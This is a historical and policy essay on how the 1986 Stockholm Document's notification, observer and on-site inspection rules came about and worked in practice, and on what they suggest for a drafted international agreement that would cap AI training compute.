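# The 1986 Stockholm Document as a model for AI agreements

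## How 35 states came to accept military inspections in 1986

Thirty-five states adopted the Stockholm Document, an agreement on military openness, in September 1986. They were the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every other European country except Albania. The governments promised to announce large military exercises in advance, invite foreign observers to the bigger ones and admit inspectors at short notice. They did not agree to give up any weapons. They negotiated within the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), an East-West forum dating from the early 1970s that later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. For the first time, the Soviet government gave other states a right to inspect its conventional forces on Soviet territory.

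### Exercises that could hide an attack

NATO, led by the United States, and the Warsaw Pact, led by the Soviet Union, faced each other across a divided Germany. Western governments feared that Soviet conventional strength exposed them to surprise attack. *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (Lundin, 2019) illustrates this danger with the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Lundin worked on disarmament as a junior Swedish diplomat during the Stockholm talks.

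A military exercise was the natural cover for such an attack. An army training for war moves its armour out of barracks, masses it and sets up field headquarters, and an army preparing to invade does much the same until the last hours. A neighbouring state that sees this can assume it is harmless and risk being overrun, or mobilise in response and perhaps start the war it fears.

According to the memoirs of Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation at Stockholm, Soviet exercises did rehearse an attack. Lundin quotes his account of trying to persuade Marshal Ogarkov, then head of the Soviet general staff, that openness would serve Soviet interests. Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres. Five black arrows ran into West Germany from the east, and hatching along the border marked where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. Telling NATO about exercises would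 therefore have revealed the war plan. This is one man's recollection, published in 2009, but it explains why the general staff fought measures that would not have required it to give up any weapons.

### From Helsinki to Madrid

Soviet diplomats had wanted an all-European security conference since 1954, when Foreign Minister Molotov proposed a collective security treaty with the United States as only an observer. According to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, NATO governments set conditions for such a conference: full participation for the United States and Canada, human rights on the agenda, a peaceful settlement over Berlin, and talks on troop cuts in Central Europe. The conference produced the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975.

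The Final Act contained a few confidence-building measures (CBMs), steps that make a state's intentions easier to read without limiting its weapons. The only firm commitment was to give 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops, and it was politically but not legally binding. Each government decided whether to announce smaller manoeuvres or troop movements and whether to invite observers. On Soviet territory, the notice requirement applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders. The Act gave states no right to check on each other's military activities.

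The weak points showed in September 1981, while the Polish government was struggling with the Solidarity trade union. The Soviet Union held an exercise called ZAPAD-81 with about 100,000 troops and, by the American account, gave no notification. Robert Barry, who headed the US delegation at Stockholm, described the dispute in written answers to Congress, printed in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986). When American diplomats complained, Soviet officials replied that the exercise had taken place outside the 250-kilometre strip. Washington could only protest. It also protested against smaller exercises that year as attempts to intimidate. Barry added that Eastern governments had invited observers to fewer than half of the exercises they announced. Lundin remembers a joke that CBM stood for "calorie building meals", because observers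 who did attend were fed well but learned little.

France proposed a new conference to agree on stronger measures. The CSCE's follow-up meeting in Madrid, which ran from November 1980 to September 1983, agreed to hold it in Stockholm and set four requirements. The new measures had to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and they had to apply to the whole of Europe, including Soviet territory as far east as the Ural Mountains. They would cover activity in the surrounding seas and air space only if it was part of a larger activity on land. Measures that met these requirements were called confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs), to distinguish them from the weaker confidence-building measures (CBMs) agreed at Helsinki.

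The Madrid mandate, however, asked for "adequate forms of verification" without naming inspection. Soviet diplomats had long held that each state could monitor the others' confidence-building measures with its national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors). Barry answered that most of the 35 states had no such means, so inspection was the only check open to all of them.

### Declarations or measures

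The conference opened on 17 January 1984, at a bad moment. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner the previous September, new American missiles were arriving in West Germany, and Foreign Minister Gromyko used the opening to attack the United States. A week later NATO's 16 members tabled six measures:

- an exchange of information on how their forces were organised and where they were
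- annual forecasts of military activities
- 45 days' notice of exercises, at much lower thresholds than Helsinki's
- observers at every announced activity
- on-site inspection
- better means of communication

The Soviet Union and its allies wanted declarations instead. They proposed a treaty on the non-use of force, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, zones free of nuclear or chemical weapons, and cuts in military budgets. NATO objected mainly that nobody could verify these. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a government means its promise not to strike first with nuclear weapons. The quarrel took up the first eighteen months, and Lundin reports that Grinevsky's instructions were to muddle through and keep the conference going.

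Western governments wanted only limited openness. The United States refused to announce independent naval movements because it wanted its fleets to be unpredictable. It also rejected a proposal from the neutral and non-aligned states to cap the size and duration of exercises, because NATO held larger ones than anyone else. Early in the conference, Lundin toured the capitals to propose letting states hold larger exercises if they announced them further ahead. The proposal failed because NATO wanted to keep large alert exercises, which commanders call without warning their own troops.

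Four neutral states, Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, did most of the mediating. They carried proposals between the alliances and helped arrange direct contacts between the Soviet and American delegations. In 1985 a procedural agreement limited the drafting to militarily significant and verifiable measures, which excluded the declaratory nuclear proposals. Working groups formed at the end of the year.

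Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, and the State Department's history credits their summit with giving the Stockholm talks political impetus. But on 16 April 1986 the White House was still complaining that the East was reluctant to start drafting and that time would run out on 19 September (Reagan Library, 1986). The states had not yet agreed on inspection.

### Why Moscow equated inspection with spying

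The fullest Soviet explanation comes from two Foreign Ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), in *Verification*. Their account begins in 1928, when Soviet diplomats proposed on-site inspection where there was good reason to suspect a breach. The American government of the 1920s would not tolerate inspection by foreigners. The two countries' positions reversed in the nuclear age. The United States was the stronger nuclear power through the 1950s and 1960s, and Soviet leaders reasoned that inspectors who arrived before any disarmament would only be collecting intelligence for the Americans. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air. The Soviet Union refused because the photographs could have helped American planners to aim their bombs.

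This led to a rule that inspection could only accompany disarmament. Confidence-building measures destroy no weapons, so the rule excluded inspectors from them entirely. Kokeyev and Androsov think the policy made sense while the Soviet Union was weaker but became outdated once the two sides reached nuclear parity around 1970. They were serving officials writing at the height of Gorbachev's reforms, when the official line was to criticize earlier policy. Still, the fear they describe was reasonable, because an inspector who can tell whether a division is preparing to attack can also tell where it is.

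Gorbachev changed the policy in two steps. On 15 January 1986 he offered on-site inspection as part of a programme to eliminate nuclear weapons. That spring, Barry told Congress that Soviet delegates in Stockholm had argued that the offer covered only disarmament agreements and that inspection was not "appropriate" for CSBMs. The old rule therefore stayed in force until the second step, when Gorbachev dropped it in the summer. Lundin writes that the new leadership gave the military harsh instructions to accept CSBMs, especially on-site inspection.

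Factors outside the talks also contributed. The Soviet government wanted a European disarmament conference to follow, and American officials had made clear it would not get one without a result in Stockholm. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze was due in Washington on 19 September, the closing day, to discuss a second summit. Barry believed his threats to walk away had become more credible after the United States blocked the final document of another CSCE meeting, in Bern. He gave most of the credit for the agreement to NATO's unity, while Kokeyev and Androsov give it to new thinking in Moscow. The timing favours the Soviet officials' explanation, because NATO had been asking for inspection since January 1984 but the Soviet leadership was new. But NATO's persistence probably decided what that leadership had to concede.

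### August and September 1986

When the talks resumed on 19 August, Stars and Stripes (1986) reported, the Soviet delegation told the conference that it was prepared to accept some on-site inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets in Accord on Troop Moves* describes another bargain reached that month. Washington agreed to give notice of American troops arriving in Europe, and Moscow agreed to a specific list of activities that states would have to announce. NATO had first wanted notice whenever troops left their garrisons, but Soviet negotiators had objected that this would cover class picnics.

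Then Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, came to Stockholm, the first chief of the Soviet general staff to visit a Western country. He announced that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection of its territory on three conditions: no more than two inspections a year, only in Soviet aircraft, and none over restricted military areas. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, the fullest press account, dates the speech to "the end of August". *The World* (1986), a news brief in the same paper, reports that the United States and NATO welcomed the Soviet acceptance on the Friday before 2 September, which makes that day, 29 August, the most likely date.

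The last major dispute was over whose aircraft inspectors would use. NATO diplomats feared that a host with something to hide would supply a defective plane. They suggested aircraft from a neutral country, with one navigator from the Soviet air force and one from the inspecting state, and they asked for five inspections a year. On 17 September, with days left in the talks, the New York Times reported that Washington was ready to settle for Soviet aircraft. Barry called the leak damaging but doubted that it had changed the outcome, since the Eastern delegations were already planning to stall until it was too late to agree on neutral aircraft. Under the final text, the two states choose the aircraft by mutual agreement. The inspecting state therefore could not insist on its own plane or a neutral one, and Barry told Congress that the East had secured the use of the host's aircraft.

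The mandate required the conference to end on 19 September. That evening the delegates stopped the clock by common consent and kept bargaining over thresholds through the weekend. They adopted the Document on 22 September but dated it the 19th.

### What each side paid

NATO got most of the package it had proposed in 1984, above all inspections that states could not refuse, and it got the larger zone promised at Madrid. It did not get an exchange of information on the location and make-up of forces in peacetime. Barry complained that the Soviet side would not even agree to identify the divisions taking part in an exercise, which Western governments had done routinely since 1975. The notification threshold was 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The troop figure was about half of Helsinki's but more than twice the 6,000 that NATO had once sought.

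The Soviet Union had proposed a treaty on the non-use of force and got a reaffirmation of the principle instead. Western drafters added a sentence applying the principle between allies, aimed at the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in other socialist states. Moscow kept its restricted areas and the prospect of wider talks on conventional forces, which opened in Vienna in 1989. It gave up its nuclear declarations, its demand for notice of independent naval and air exercises, and its forty-year-old doctrine on inspection. The neutral states got a stronger regime but not the ceiling on exercises they had proposed. Lundin recalls Swedish disappointment that no all-European disarmament conference followed.

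All of this was "politically binding". The Document is not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it, and it took effect on 1 January 1987, little more than three months after its adoption. That speed mattered because the US Senate had never ratified the previous East-West arms agreement, the SALT II treaty of 1979. But no court or sanction could enforce the commitments. Barry said that if a state breached them, the others could inspect it and could suspend their own obligations. A senator asked what would stop the Soviet Union from ignoring the rules as it had in 1981. "Nothing," Barry answered, adding that a violation would now have greater political consequences. In a statement of 22 September, also in the Reagan Library (1986), Reagan described the inspection provisions as very different from those the United States would need to verify actual cuts in forces.

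People who design agreements on advanced AI look to this case because the rivals in Stockholm accepted each other's inspectors while both were still planning for war with each other. This contradicts the common belief that governments must trust each other before they allow inspections. The rivals agreed only after a change of leadership in Moscow and more than two years of talks, which is why Lundin suggests that an inspection agreement may be an outcome of a political process rather than its first step.

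## Advance notice and invited observers

Paragraphs 29 to 62 of the text published by the U.S. Department of State contain the rules on announcing and observing military exercises. The more troops an exercise involved, the earlier the host had to announce it and the more it had to show observers.

### What states had to announce

Governments had to give written notice through diplomatic channels at least 42 days before an activity began. The host state had to give notice even if none of its own troops took part. West Germany therefore had to announce a large American exercise on its soil, and the United States also had to announce it if its contingent reached the threshold.

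A land exercise required notice if it involved at least 13,000 troops, including support troops, or at least 300 battle tanks. The forces also had to form a division or at least two brigades or regiments, and to exercise together under a single operational command. The threshold for amphibious landings and parachute drops was 3,000 troops. Aircraft alone could not trigger a notice, but the host had to include them in one if it expected 200 or more sorties. The same thresholds of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks applied to forces arriving in Europe from outside, such as American reinforcements, and to forces gathering at one point within Europe.

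The notice followed a fixed form. It gave the exercise's name, purpose, dates and level of command, and the number of troops from each state. It listed the number and type of divisions, the tanks, the anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles, the heavier artillery and the helicopters. It also divided the exercise into phases, from the first transfers to the return home, with dates, coordinates and a tactical purpose for each. Governments did not have to name the divisions, an omission Barry complained about, but other states could still check the exercise against the notice. If a host had announced two divisions in an area until 10 June, a third division, or tanks still in the field on 20 June, would need explaining.

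### Calendars and the limits on very large exercises

By 15 November each year, every state sent the others a calendar of its notifiable activities for the following year. Each entry gave the exercise's purpose, area, expected number of troops, planned length and a 14-day window for its start. A state could add exercises later, with the usual 42 days' notice, but was supposed to keep such additions "as few as possible".

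The host of an exercise with 18,000 troops starting on 1 June 1988, for example, would have had to enter it in the calendar by 15 November 1987 and send the detailed notice by 20 April 1988. The host would have sent invitations to observers with the notice, and states would have had 21 days to reply.

Larger exercises needed more warning:

| Troops in a land exercise | What the host had to do |
|---|---|
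| 13,000 or more (or 300 tanks) | List it in the calendar if already planned; give 42 days' notice |
| 17,000 or more | Also invite observers |
| More than 40,000 | Also send an outline by 15 November two calendar years ahead; no exercise unless it is in the annual calendar |
| More than 75,000 | No exercise unless the host sent that two-year outline |

A state planning an exercise with 80,000 troops in 1989 therefore had to announce it by 15 November 1987, enter it in the calendar a year later, and then give the usual notification. If the state missed the first date, it could cut the exercise to 75,000 troops or wait until 1990.

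The bans on unannounced exercises of more than 40,000 and 75,000 troops are known as constraining provisions because they limited what armies could do, in addition to requiring governments to disclose their plans. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, lists narrowing a state's military options as one aim of such "operational" arms control. A general staff could hold an exercise of any size, but it could not decide in April to assemble 50,000 troops in July without breaking a public commitment. Neighbours who saw such a force gathering could protest without first working out its purpose.

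A host could start an exercise of more than 40,000 troops just 47 days after announcing it, by listing it on 15 November and beginning on 1 January, although the State Department's summary describes such exercises as prohibited unless announced "a year in advance". The 75,000-troop rule required at least about thirteen and a half months' notice. Neither rule limited how many large exercises a state could hold. Some analysts thought little of measures like these, and Blackwill and Legro, in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, report the gibe that they were "arms control junk food".

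### What hosts had to show

Inviting foreign officers to manoeuvres was an old European custom, which Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, traces to before the First World War. The Stockholm Document made it a duty, requiring the host to invite all the other states to any notifiable exercise with at least 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for a landing or parachute assault. The copy on the European history site CVCE gives the first figure as 7,000, but this is a misprint. The State Department's text has 17,000 in both the relevant paragraph and the summary. A threshold of 7,000 would also have had no effect, because the duty covered only land exercises that had already reached the higher notification level.

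Each state could send two observers, military or civilian, so a host might have to house and transport 68 of them. Their task was to confirm that the exercise was not threatening and matched the notice. The host briefed them at the start, gave them a map, and updated them daily. It had to let them watch the main combat units directly and, "whenever possible", visit some units and talk to commanders and soldiers. The observers had diplomatic immunity, and the host had to let them contact their embassies.

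The host kept control of the visit, however. Its officers chose the route, and the observers had to follow their instructions. The host supplied the observation equipment and could examine the observers' own binoculars before approving them. It did not have to show restricted locations, installations or defence sites. The main improvement on the Helsinki practice was that observers could stay from the moment the exercise reached the observation threshold until it finally fell below it, so a host could no longer satisfy the rule with a one-day display.

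States used these rules from the first year. In Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, defence minister Ian Stewart counted 17 exercises open to observers in 1987, eight by the Warsaw Pact and nine by NATO. Another three had followed by late April 1988, and Finland had just become the first neutral host. Britain had sent observers to every relevant exercise. Eastern states had invited observers only inconsistently during the Helsinki years, so eight open Warsaw Pact exercises in one year was a real change. Hansard (1989) records another British minister, Archie Hamilton, telling Parliament in October that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the Document. Both ministers' own alliance had helped write the rules, but they had little reason to flatter the Warsaw Pact.

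### Surprise exercises and divided ones

Six weeks' public notice would defeat the purpose of an alert exercise, so paragraph 32 exempted activities from this requirement if the troops were not told about them in advance. The government had to announce such an activity only when the troops began to move, and had to invite observers only if the activity lasted more than 72 hours. An alert with 35,000 troops could therefore start without warning and finish three days later without foreign observers.

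The exemption suited NATO, but it also let an army preparing a surprise attack call its mobilisation an alert and send the notice as the tanks left their barracks. It covered the 42 days' notice but not, on a plain reading, the ban on exercises that involved more than 40,000 troops and were missing from the calendar. Other states could also demand an inspection.

The other loophole was in the definition of an exercise, since the thresholds applied to a "single activity" under a single command. A state could run two exercises of 12,000 troops side by side, under separate headquarters, and announce neither. States had to describe on the notice form how an activity related to other notifiable activities, but they did not have to file a form when each part stayed below the threshold.

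The best-known dispute over an observer threshold arose in 2017 under the Vienna Document, Stockholm's successor, which by then required states to invite observers to exercises involving at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad-2017. Western governments argued that other Russian exercises at the same time were part of the same operation and that the true total was several times larger, which Russia denied. When the threshold is a number, a government that wants to avoid observers knows exactly how large an exercise it can declare.

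### A draft agreement on training runs

The most detailed AI counterpart comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. Its precedents are mostly nuclear, chemical and naval treaties, and it does not cite Stockholm or any other CSCE agreement.

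The draft sorts training runs, the computations that set or change an AI model's parameters, by their size in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers could carry out runs below 10²² FLOP freely. The draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to report to a central technical body before the run began and supply all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation.

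These reports are in effect applications for permission, because American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. Under a companion text, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a run could go ahead if the international agency did not reply within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. The November 2025 draft has no such deadline. Under the Stockholm Document, by contrast, a state that had given proper notice could hold its exercise even if other states objected.

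Two other clauses deal with hardware. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. Stockholm's rules on troop transfers are a loose parallel to this notice requirement. The register goes further than anything agreed in 1986, because it resembles the peacetime inventory of forces that NATO asked for and did not get.

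The closest match to Stockholm is in an appendix, where Scher and colleagues sketch how governments might work up to the full agreement. In the second of six stages, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and deployments, and once a year exchange confidential information on their most consequential systems and data centres. Such notices would not require permission or a ban. Their stated purpose, like that of the annual exchange, is to stop either country from mistaking rapid AI progress for preparations to attack. Scher and colleagues call the sequence hypothetical and do not recommend it, but MIRI's *Summary* repeats the second stage as part of a plausible path to adoption.

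### Whether notice would work for computation

Stockholm's notices were useful partly because other states could often tell when one was missing, since tens of thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks are hard to hide from satellites. The drafters say large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size, waste heat and power supply. They think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

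But finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. From above, a building used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer questions with an old one. The draft therefore relies on continuous monitoring inside declared sites, with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared computations. It would also allow limits on the connections between chips, since training currently needs far more bandwidth than ordinary use. If inspectors still could not tell training from ordinary use, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This is a serious answer, but it would replace a visit of a few days by invited observers with a permanent foreign presence.

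The speed of training is a further difficulty. An army needs weeks to assemble a large force, so neighbours given 42 days' notice learned of the force before it had assembled. By the drafters' figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, and 100,000 could do it in under three. Once the chips are in place, a developer can prepare in private and finish before a foreign government has reacted. Moving chips takes longer, which is a good reason to register them and track their movements instead of relying on notice of training runs.

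### Choosing a threshold that lasts

A division of 13,000 soldiers was about as dangerous in 1990 as in 1986, but a training run of fixed size produces a more capable model every year as developers improve their algorithms. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep covering models of the same ability, a threshold that starts at T would have to fall to T/3ⁿ after n years. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, at the edge of monitoring, would produce a model as capable as one from today's banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress also comes in jumps, and the same research attributes a sevenfold saving in computation to one design, the transformer.

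The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They use computation as a proxy because inspectors can measure it, much as Stockholm used troop numbers as a proxy for the ability to attack. To leave a margin, they set the ceiling slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. They counted between 50 and 100 existing models above that ceiling. Stockholm's thresholds made ordinary large exercises public, whereas this ceiling would forbid work that leading companies already do.

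The draft has two ways of keeping the threshold up to date. First, the technical body would test newly trained models, and its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, though either Washington or Beijing could veto the change after 30 days. Second, to keep the threshold from becoming outdated, the draft would ban research that makes training much more efficient and restrict monitored runs to an approved list of techniques. The threshold's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is harder to verify than the size of a run. A notification system without such a ban would need a threshold that falls on a fixed schedule or is renegotiated often.

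### Divided runs and private companies

A developer could split a run among small clusters, much as an army can split an exercise. The draft guards against this mainly by setting a low limit on unregistered hardware. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if fast connections joined them or if they worked on the same task, and governments would promise not to split clusters to avoid registration. The draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

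These clauses deal better with training split across locations than with training split over time. The limits apply to each run, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train a model in many steps, each just under 10²² FLOP, and argue that none of them had to be reported. Monitors inside a registered data centre might notice the pattern, but the text should make clear whether it is a breach. A cumulative limit for each model would close this gap.

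Finally, the governments that signed the Stockholm Document commanded the armies they reported on, but companies run most of the largest AI projects, and a government may not know what a company plans to train next month. Scher and colleagues would make each government answerable for every organisation in its jurisdiction, and they point to the American law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. They would also require reporting of chip clusters and protect whistleblowers. To protect trade secrets, reviewers could examine code and data only under supervision at the training site and could not take storage devices away. But the technical body would pass everything it learned to both the American and Chinese governments, so an American company would have to accept that the government of its main foreign rival could learn about its work.

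The governments that signed the Stockholm Document could start sending notices within months because they only had to instruct their own defence ministries. A similar AI agreement would first need national laws that require companies to report and penalise false reports.

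## Inspection on demand

Paragraphs 63 to 98 of the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) gave every participating state the right to send inspectors to any other, and the receiving state could not refuse until a yearly quota ran out. Unlike observers, who attended announced exercises at the host's invitation, inspectors came because another government doubted an announcement or suspected an unannounced exercise.

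### From request to report

The inspecting state had to submit a request giving its reasons, the coordinates of the area, its preferred point of entry, and whether it would inspect from the ground, the air or both. The receiving state had to answer within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. It then had to get the team to the area "without delay", but no limit in hours was set. The inspection had to end within 48 hours of the team's arrival in the area, and the inspecting state sent a report to all the participants.

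If Britain had sent Moscow a request at 8 a.m. on a Monday, the answer would have been due by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and the team could have entered the Soviet Union by 8 p.m. that day. If it reached the area at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, it could have stayed until 2 a.m. on Friday. A host could run an alert exercise for 72 hours without observers, but a government that requested an inspection as soon as the troops moved could have had inspectors in the country halfway through, in time to see part of the exercise.

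Under paragraph 72, the host could dispute the reasons for a request, but the dispute could not prevent or delay the visit. Without this rule, a government hiding a division could have prolonged the argument until the division had left.

The team of up to four inspectors could split into two groups and return to the area as often as they liked within the 48 hours. They used their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, whereas observers needed the host's approval even for binoculars. In the air, they chose the route, speed and altitude, and could leave the flight plan to look at something more closely. But they had to give directions through a host representative on board and use the host's communications equipment. One inspector could check the navigation instruments at any time, which made it harder for the crew to fly the team to the wrong place.

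### Three visits a year

No state had to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. Hosts could not refuse a request for being poorly justified, so the quota protected them from harassment. It also meant NATO's 16 members had to share three inspections a year for all Soviet territory west of the Urals.

Under the quota, three friendly inspections by Warsaw Pact allies in January would have closed the Soviet Union to NATO inspectors until the following year. To prevent this, Annex IV, a statement by the conference chairman, recorded that states would not use their alliances to circumvent the purposes of the inspection system. It left the details to interpretative statements in the conference journal.

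### What stayed closed

Paragraph 74 gave inspectors "access, entry and unobstructed survey" in the area they had named, so they could, for example, count a column of tanks. But they could not enter places where access was normally restricted, military and other defence installations, naval vessels, or military vehicles and aircraft.

Under the paragraph, restricted areas were to be as few and as small as possible, to stop hosts from abusing the exemption. If notifiable activities could take place in an area, the host could restrict only certain installations within it. The exemption was tolerable because an army preparing to attack has to leave its barracks, and inspectors could then see it.

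### The record from 1987 to 1990

American officers carried out the first inspection on Soviet soil near Minsk in late August 1987. The yearbooks of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute date it differently, with 28–30 August in SIPRI (1988) and 25 August to 1 September in SIPRI (1989). The shorter period fits the 48-hour limit, and the longer one may include the request and travel. Two weeks later, Britain inspected a joint Soviet and East German exercise near Cottbus. The American government reported that both hosts had fully met their responsibilities, despite questions about restricted areas and trouble with the British team's communications. In October the Soviet Union inspected a Turkish exercise near Istanbul.

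SIPRI counts 18 inspections in the first two years, five in 1987 and 13 in 1988. NATO states carried out nine and Warsaw Pact states carried out nine, always on the other alliance's territory, and the neutral states took no part. In 1988 the Soviet Union and West Germany each received three inspections, the most a state had to accept in a year. The Soviet Union reached that limit in mid-October, so it could have refused any request for the last ten weeks of the year.

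Only two of the 18 visits, one by each alliance, went to activities the host had not notified. The other 16 were to notified exercises, so inspectors got very little practice at finding concealed ones.

SIPRI obtained eight of the inspection reports, four American, three Soviet and one West German. The recurring complaints were late starts, underpowered communications equipment for NATO teams, and areas that hosts called restricted. Inspectors also struggled to judge the scope of an activity because they could not reach the right places or people. No inspecting state charged that an exercise differed from its notice, and after the first nine inspections the British government told Parliament that nobody had found evidence of non-compliance (Hansard, April 1988). This is good evidence that hosts cooperated, but weaker evidence that the notices were accurate, since a team that cannot gauge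 the size of an exercise may miss a false figure.

The only complaint about compliance in 1988 did not depend on an inspection. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia accused West Germany of not sending the two-year advance outline for Certain Challenge, an American exercise on West German territory. The United States had sent one for 60,000 to 75,000 troops, but the exercise grew to 128,500. In December 1990 Douglas Hogg, a British foreign office minister, described inspection as a "routine and regular" part of implementing the Document (Hansard (1990)).

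### Four inspectors, then resident teams

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, just over three months after the Minsk inspection. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in all. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, describes a much larger operation than Stockholm's. Teams of ten could visit 130 Soviet and 31 American sites within the first 60 days. Together, the two countries could carry out more than 340 inspections in the first full year. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for three to 13 years.

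The treaty also allowed surprise visits. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base* (1988) puts the limit at 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and fewer after that.

SIPRI credits the Stockholm inspections with setting the precedent for those in the INF Treaty, which is partly right. The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy missiles, so even Moscow's old rule, which tied inspection to disarmament, would have allowed inspections. Stockholm's contribution was probably experience. By the time the treaty was ready to sign, officers on both sides had admitted foreign inspectors at short notice without serious harm.

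### Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025, any government could request a challenge inspection of a site where it suspected dangerous AI activity. If an executive council approved the request, the suspected state would have to give access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, outsiders could watch the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, the same limit as in the INF Treaty's first three years. The clause resembles the Stockholm Document's inspection provisions, but Scher and colleagues modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

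The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The inspection article makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so unless the council's own rules add one, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. *Article X*, an undated version of the clause on the website of If Anyone Builds It, the book that argues MIRI's case, requires only a majority, but on a council of two that still means both votes.

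Both older agreements avoided this serious weakness. Stockholm had no council to persuade, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, with neither the accuser nor the accused voting. A rule like Stockholm's paragraph 72 would fix the draft, and the quota would protect against frivolous requests.

Stockholm's 36 hours ran from the request, while the draft's 24 hours would run from the council's decision, for which the article sets no deadline. Watching the exits in the meantime would help keep chips from leaving, but an operator could still delete a model or send it out over a network.

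### What a quota can find

A quota of three inspections is almost useless if inspectors choose sites at random. Suppose a country has 60 data centres and one of them is breaking the agreement all year. Inspectors who visit three of the 60 have a 5% chance of including it, and those who visit 20 have a 33% chance. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which concerns the search for nuclear warheads on satellites, treats such sampling as drawing from an urn without replacement. It also allows for inspectors who fail to recognise a violation when they see it. If they recognise it with probability κ, visits to n of N sites find a single violator with probability κn/N.

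Intelligence improves inspectors' odds by narrowing where they look. Suppose satellite images, chip sales records or an informant produce a list of six suspicious sites, with an 80% chance that the violator is on it. Inspecting three of those sites would then have a 40% chance of finding the violator, eight times the chance with randomly chosen sites.

| Case, with 60 sites | 3 visits | 20 visits |
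|---|---|---|
| One violator, random visits | 5% | 33% |
| Three violators, random visits | 14% | 71% |
| One violator, random visits, inspectors miss it half the time | 2.5% | 17% |
| One violator, 80% likely to be on a list of six | 40% | 85% |

Stockholm's small inspection quota made sense because states could also use national technical means, as the Document acknowledged. A government with satellites could save its one inspection for the place it was worried about.

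The calculation assumes that inspectors know of all 60 sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be identified. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place would be difficult, but the paper does not rule it out. A random sample of declared sites would not include a hidden one, so inspectors would have to rely on intelligence and whistleblowers to find it.

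### A data centre is a closed installation

Inspectors under the Stockholm Document looked for divisions in open country and accepted that they could not enter closed installations. A data centre is a closed installation, so the same rules, applied unchanged to AI, would keep inspectors outside it. The violation would be a computation on the chips inside, and even an inspector standing in the server hall could not see what the chips were doing. In the formula above, κ could be close to zero.

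The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem because keeping a chip cluster off the register would itself be a violation. Challenge inspectors who found 5,000 AI chips in an unregistered warehouse would not need to know what the chips had computed. A short, Stockholm-style visit could therefore work for undeclared sites, provided that the inspectors could go inside.

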